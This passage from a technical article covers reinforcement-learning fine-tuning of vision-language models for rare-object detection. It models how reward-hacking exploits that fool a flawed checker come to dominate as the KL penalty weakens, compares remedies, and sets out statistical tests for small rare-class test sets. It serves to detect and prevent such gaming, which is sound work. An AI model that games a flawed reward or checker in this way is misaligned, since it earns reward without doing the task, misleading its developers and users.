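| β | Easy input: correct | Easy input: exploit | Hard input: correct | Hard input: exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
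| 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

On the hard input, the exploit starts half as common as the correct output, so it takes over even under a much stronger penalty. The correct output's share does not exceed 0.27 at any β. Sampling makes this worse because most groups contain no correct output. A group of eight that contains the exploit has an 87% chance of having no correct output to compete with it.

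This is a calculation that assumes exploits are as common and as highly rewarded on hard inputs as on easy ones. None of these studies measured reward hacking on rare classes in a detector. Designers still have good reason to check the reward separately on hard inputs, because the same setting can improve results on common images and worsen them on difficult ones.

### Comparing the remedies

The strength of a KL penalty depends on the scale of the reward. Yao and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.04 with rewards that differed by several points. In the formula for the optimum, a reward difference of 1.5 at β = 0.04 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output by exp(37.5), or about 10¹⁶. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the exact number, but a penalty this weak would not have prevented hacking in a longer run. The coefficient is also usually the same for every input,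 although the three-output example shows that easy and hard inputs can respond very differently.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, early stopping had the same effect as the penalty, and it leaves the training objective unchanged. To decide when to stop, designers need either a trustworthy bound on the angle between the reward and the intended objective or regular measurements of the intended objective. Measurements that use the same flawed checker as the reward will not show when to stop. Stopping at the best point for the hard input in the example still leaves the correct output at only 27%.

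Combining several rewards can remove an exploit that fools only one of them. If a second reward gives the correct output 0.7 and the exploit 0.3, and the combined reward is the lower of the two scores, the correct output still gets 0.7 and the exploit gets 0.3, so stronger optimisation favours the correct output. This works only if the rewards have different weaknesses. If three judges each err independently on 20% of images, their majority vote is wrong on about 10%. If all three misjudge the same unusual wheelchair, the majority vote is wrong too. Yao and colleagues cite research on image generation in which combining rewards only partly reduced hacking.

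If a check is one term in a summed reward, an output that fails it can make up the lost reward through the other terms. Yao and colleagues suggest using checks of visual evidence as a gate instead, so that an output that fails gets no credit from the other terms. The checker then needs to be accurate, because the gate would also remove all credit from a correct answer that the checker wrongly rejects.

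Designers can also keep a learned reward model up to date by collecting new judgements on the policy's latest outputs and retraining the model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same optimisation into k rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, adds b·d·ln k to the gold score. New labels help most where the policy has moved away from the reward model's original training data.

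Of these remedies, only correcting the checker makes stronger optimisation useful again. If the exploit in the hard example earns a reward of 0.2, like any other miss, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the share of correct outputs from 29% to above 99.9%. With the flawed checker, the same change reduced that share from 21% to 4%. Designers should therefore improve the checks on hard inputs before they weaken the penalty or train for longer.

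## Testing whether the rare cases have improved

Better checks make a rising reward more believable, but only a test on new images can show whether the model now finds more rare objects. An overall score can rise even when performance on a rare class falls. In *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026), which adds generated images to the training data of a driving detector, regenerating the whole training set raised mAP by 2.08 points but lowered average precision on bicycles, one of the three classes with the fewest boxes. Scores for single groups can be unreliable because they may rest on few examples. If a test set contains only 20 wheelchair users, chance alone can change the number detected by several.

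### The test procedure

1. Fix the rare groups before training. If a team chooses them after seeing the results, it will tend to pick groups that improved by luck. *GazeLT* (2025), a study of chest X-rays, defined its rare findings as those with fewer than 100 patients in the training set. Counting patients or people is safer than counting images, since many images can show the same person.
2. Hold out data that no reward has touched, and split it by scene or patient so that the same person cannot appear on both sides. Data that helped to choose a checkpoint or a training image no longer qualifies. The *DriveDreamer-RSI* team measured the detector on the validation set after every round and generated new images for its weak classes. The later gains on that set may therefore overstate the gains on new scenes.
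3. Score the model with a metric that was not the reward. After training on IoU, for example, the team can report recall and false alarms for each group, with matches judged by the distance between box centres.
4. Compare the result with a tuned supervised baseline that had the same starting model, images and tuning effort. Simple resampling may already help. In *GA-EIRFS* (2026), a sampling method for lidar detectors raised average precision on the rare group from 0.393 to 0.410 in one run, and on the frequent group from 0.712 to 0.716.
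5. Check the common classes for losses. The *GazeLT* method improved accuracy on rare findings but lowered it by about 5% on common ones.
6. Read a random sample of outputs whose reward rose, next to the old outputs for the same images. Yao and colleagues' newly rewarded failure rate is one way to summarise the result. If a reader finds no bad output among 100, the true share could still be as high as 3.7%.

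### What 20 objects can show

Suppose the old model finds 10 of the 20 wheelchair users and the new one finds 14. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true recall that is reasonably compatible with such a result. The usual formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it fails on small test sets. As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out, the interval shrinks to nothing when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. The Wilson interval avoids this:

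[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured recall, n the number of objects and z = 1.96.

| Objects found | Recall | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 28.1% to 71.9% | 29.9% to 70.1% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 49.9% to 90.1% | 48.1% to 85.5% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 140 of 200 | 70% | 63.6% to 76.4% | 63.3% to 75.9% |

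If a system gets 10 of 20 rare objects right before reinforcement learning and 14 of 20 right after it, the 95% Wilson intervals for the two success rates overlap between 48% and 70%, so the 20-point gain could easily be luck. The same gain on 200 objects would be convincing.

These intervals assume that the objects are independent, but twenty boxes around one person in a video are closer to one observation than to twenty. A cluster bootstrap allows for this by resampling whole scenes. It draws scenes at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the test set, then recomputes the difference between the models. It repeats both steps thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Even this interval is unreliable with only a handful of scenes.

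### Comparing the models on the same images

Both models were tested on the same objects, but comparing two separate intervals ignores this. Objects that both models find, or both miss, don't show which model is better, so McNemar's test uses only the objects on which the models differ. If training made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss.

A rise from 10 to 14 could consist of four gains and no losses. The probability of a result at least this one-sided, in either direction, is 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125. This is the p-value, and researchers usually ask for a value below 0.05. The same rise could also consist of seven gains and three losses:

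| Gained | Lost | Exact p-value | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

The mid-p version of the test counts only half the probability of the observed result, which makes the test less conservative. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends it for paired right-or-wrong results on 15 to 100 test items. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses the exact version when the models differ on fewer than 25 items. Under either version, an improvement from 10 to 14 correct out of 20 is not significant at the 0.05 level.

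Testing many groups makes false discoveries more likely. With 13 independent groups and no real change, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49%. A team can avoid much of this risk by naming one or two main groups in advance. It should also repeat the training with several random seeds, because a paired test compares two finished models and does not measure how much results vary between training runs.

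### Why a test set wears out

Each time a team changes its model after looking at the test score, it fits the model a little more closely to the test images. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), if a team fixes k models in advance and tests them on n examples, the largest error in the scores grows only in proportion to √(log k / n). If each model depends on the earlier scores, the error can grow in proportion to √(k / n) in the worst case. The guarantee is then worthless once k reaches n. With a group of 20 objects, that happens after 20 looks at the score.

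Reusing test sets has caused less overfitting in practice than this theory suggests. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures. Scores dropped, but models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. One explanation is that models tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves less random variation to exploit. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) offers another, that overfitting is harder when there are many classes. Neither explanation gives much reassurance about rare objects, because ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, while a rare group may have 20 objects that the model either finds or misses.

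Cross-validation and the bootstrap do not fix a test set that has been reused too many times, according to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). That paper's remedy limits what each query reveals, partly by adding noise to the answers, but a score from 20 objects is already very noisy. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) offers a more practical remedy here, which is to keep several test sets and turn the used one into a validation set after each round.

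### What higher recall can cost

Suppose one image in 1,000 contains a rare object. Further training raises recall from 70% to 90%, and the share of other images with a false alarm rises from 0.1% to 1%. In 100,000 images, the results are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases found, out of 100 | 70 | 90 |
| False alarms, out of 99,900 other images | 100 | 999 |
| Precision | 70 / 170 = 41% | 90 / 1,089 = 8% |

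Each additional object found comes with about 45 additional false alarms. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the alarms, but not if each one makes a car brake.

A balanced test set hides this drop in precision. With 100 images of each kind, precision would fall only from 99.9% to 98.9%. *VLM-AutoDrive* (Bhat, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapted vision-language models to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. About 1,000 of its 53,000 clips showed collisions, but its test set had 66 clips from each of three classes. The F1 score for collisions clearly improved, from 0.00 to 0.69, but only 132 of the test clips had no collision. On those clips, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 0.13 false alarms on average and a rate of 1% would produce 1.3, so the test cannot distinguish the two rates. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a team would need to test about 3,000 independent images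 without the object and get no false alarms.

### A driving study

In *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards*, Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath (2026) tuned Gemma-4-12B, a vision-language model, to answer multiple-choice questions about driving scenes, each with images from eight cameras. They trained it with GRPO for 500 steps, using eight samples per question from a pool of 12,297 questions. A correct answer earned +2, a wrong one −1 and an unreadable one −2, and formatting could add or subtract up to 0.75 points.

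On 5,519 test questions from 54 other scenes, accuracy rose from 73.78% to 75.43%. The model gained 215 correct answers and lost 124. A cluster bootstrap over scenes put the improvement between 0.84 and 2.41 points. In 213 of the 215 gains, the old answer was readable but wrong, so the improvement did not come from better formatting.

| Questions | Number | Correct before | Correct after | Change in points |
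|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal perception and prediction | 691 | 459 | 500 | +5.9 |
| Safety-critical perception | 253 | 165 | 167 | +0.8 |
| Safety-critical planning | 607 | 448 | 465 | +2.8 |
| Safety-critical prediction | 659 | 542 | 530 | −1.8 |
| Safety-critical scene understanding | 281 | 206 | 211 | +1.8 |
| Safety-critical captions | 158 | 91 | 96 | +3.2 |
| All safety-critical questions | 1,958 | 1,452 | 1,469 | +0.9 |

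Rickesh and colleagues conclude that an unweighted reward lets the model trade accuracy on difficult safety-critical cases for accuracy on routine ones. Their figures support this only weakly. Four of the five safety-critical categories improved, and the one that declined was among the easiest for the original model, which scored 82% on it. They do not report how many answers in each category changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If 6% of the answers in the declining category changed, as in the whole test, there would be about 14 gains and 26 losses, giving a p-value of about 0.08. This p-value is not adjusted for the 13 categories or for questions that share a scene.

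They suggest weighting safety-critical answers more heavily in the reward. In standard GRPO, this weight would cancel whenever all eight answers have the same format, for the reason explained earlier.

The study tests question answering rather than detection. Huang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feasibility and Opportunity of Autoregressive 3D Object Detection*, applied GRPO to a detector that writes a list of three-dimensional boxes from nuScenes lidar data. The reward averages an overlap score over the classes. Recall rose from 59.4 to 60.9, precision fell from 74.9 to 74.5, and the F1 score rose from 65.8 to 66.7. They give no results by class for this step. The baseline also needs tuning, because in their supplement supervised training alone reached an F1 score of 66.8 with coarser steps for the box values, although some of its box measurements were less accurate.

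Jia (2025), in *Robust Object Detection for Autonomous Driving via Curriculum-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization*, claims large gains for pedestrians and non-motorised vehicles. The paper gives no object counts or confidence intervals for these classes, and it attributes the same gains of 9.4 and 7.1 points to different datasets in different parts of the text. There still appears to be no driving study that tunes a detector with reinforcement learning and reports reliable results for rare classes.

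### A medical study

Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, trained MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, to list the findings in chest X-rays. They first fine-tuned it on 2,000 images with reasoning written by a larger model. They then trained it with GRPO on another 1,000 images, using four samples per image and a KL coefficient of 0.15. The main part of the reward was the number of findings shared by the predicted and true lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one of the lists.

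They tested the model on 518 images from CheXpert and 488 from an NIH collection, both from hospitals that had not supplied the training images. The CheXpert test covers 14 labels and the NIH test nine of these. In the table, the means over nine labels on CheXpert are calculated from the published values:

| F1 score | Original model | Supervised | Supervised, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, mean of 14 labels | 0.362 | 0.282 | 0.346 |
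| CheXpert, mean of the nine NIH labels | 0.302 | 0.264 | 0.274 |
| NIH, mean of nine labels | 0.243 | 0.299 | 0.243 |
| CheXpert, lung opacity | 0.748 | 0.161 | 0.743 |
| CheXpert, edema | 0.174 | 0.385 | 0.132 |
| CheXpert, consolidation | 0.000 | 0.205 | 0.000 |
| NIH, consolidation | 0.029 | 0.200 | 0.178 |

Berger and colleagues report that GRPO improved the CheXpert score by 23% but lowered the NIH score by 19%, and conclude that GRPO fits the model to one labelling scheme. But about two thirds of the CheXpert gain came from lung opacity, a label the NIH test does not include. On the nine labels that both tests cover, the CheXpert score rose by only 0.01. The different sets of labels therefore explain much of the difference between the two results. GRPO also mostly restored abilities that supervised fine-tuning had damaged, and the final model still scored below the original on CheXpert.

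The paper does not state how many test images show consolidation, so the fall to zero may reflect a change in only a few images. If there were 10 real cases and the model reported 10, two correct reports would give an F1 score of 0.2, and losing those two would reduce it to zero. The reward may also have contributed, because when the model has already named one correct finding, adding a doubtful second one raises the expected reward only if it is more than 50% likely to be present.

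The procedure above gives the following assessment of the two studies:

| Step | Rickesh and colleagues | Berger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rare groups | Categories from the dataset, none defined by rarity | Separate findings, but no test counts |
| Untouched data | No shared scenes in the recovered training file; choice of checkpoint undocumented | Two outside collections |
| Independent metric | No, accuracy is the main part of the reward | Partly, since F1 counts each finding equally |
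| Supervised baseline | None | Yes, but without the 1,000 extra images |
| Common groups | Reported, with small losses in two categories | Reported for every finding |
| Reading outputs | Automatic count of changed answers | Radiologists reviewed training examples; no review of final outputs reported |

Neither study shows that reinforcement learning improves rare cases more than supervised training does. Better pre-training can also produce large gains on chest X-rays. In *Med-AR* (2026), a new image encoder raised the average area under the precision-recall curve for rare findings from 0.103 to 0.144 on one public dataset, although an older encoder did better on the team's internal data.

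### When to stop a training run

A team should write down its stopping rules before training, with a number for each, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. Several signs justify stopping and reading the outputs:

- The outputs grow longer without finding more objects, as in the VLM-R1 experiments, where the model repeated its boxes.
- The outputs become repetitive. In early runs, Berger and colleagues saw this together with a sharp fall in entropy and worse validation scores. Tighter limits on each update and a KL penalty prevented it.
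- The reward rises while an independent metric stays flat. In the driving study, the logged reward went from −2.75 to +2.75, the lowest and highest possible values, while test accuracy rose by 1.65 points.
- Every group has identical rewards, as at the end of the same run, so no learning signal remains.
- Recall on a rare group falls by more than the agreed margin at several successive checks.
- The model keeps giving correct answers when the image is missing.

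The last check needs a comparison with chance. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) removed the images and videos from 522 tasks and ran a leading model three times. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four on all three attempts, which suggests lucky guesses. On some tests, a fixed answer succeeds more reliably. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that one model scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice test with a fixed layout, while scores on other tasks fell by up to 60 points.

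A stronger version of the check is to train a second copy of the model with blacked-out images. In *SeePhys Pro* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model gained about 21.2 points on one set of questions with normal training images and 19.1 with black ones, so most of the improvement on that set did not require seeing the training images. On another set, the gains were 9.6 and 3.9 points. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), by contrast, training on grey images produced essentially none of the gain, and accuracy fell to zero when researchers replaced the test images with grey ones.

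For a detector, at every checkpoint the team can repeat the earlier test in which the wheelchair is painted over, and add a few hundred grey images. If the detector draws more wheelchair boxes on these images as training continues, the team should return to the last checkpoint before the increase and correct the reward.
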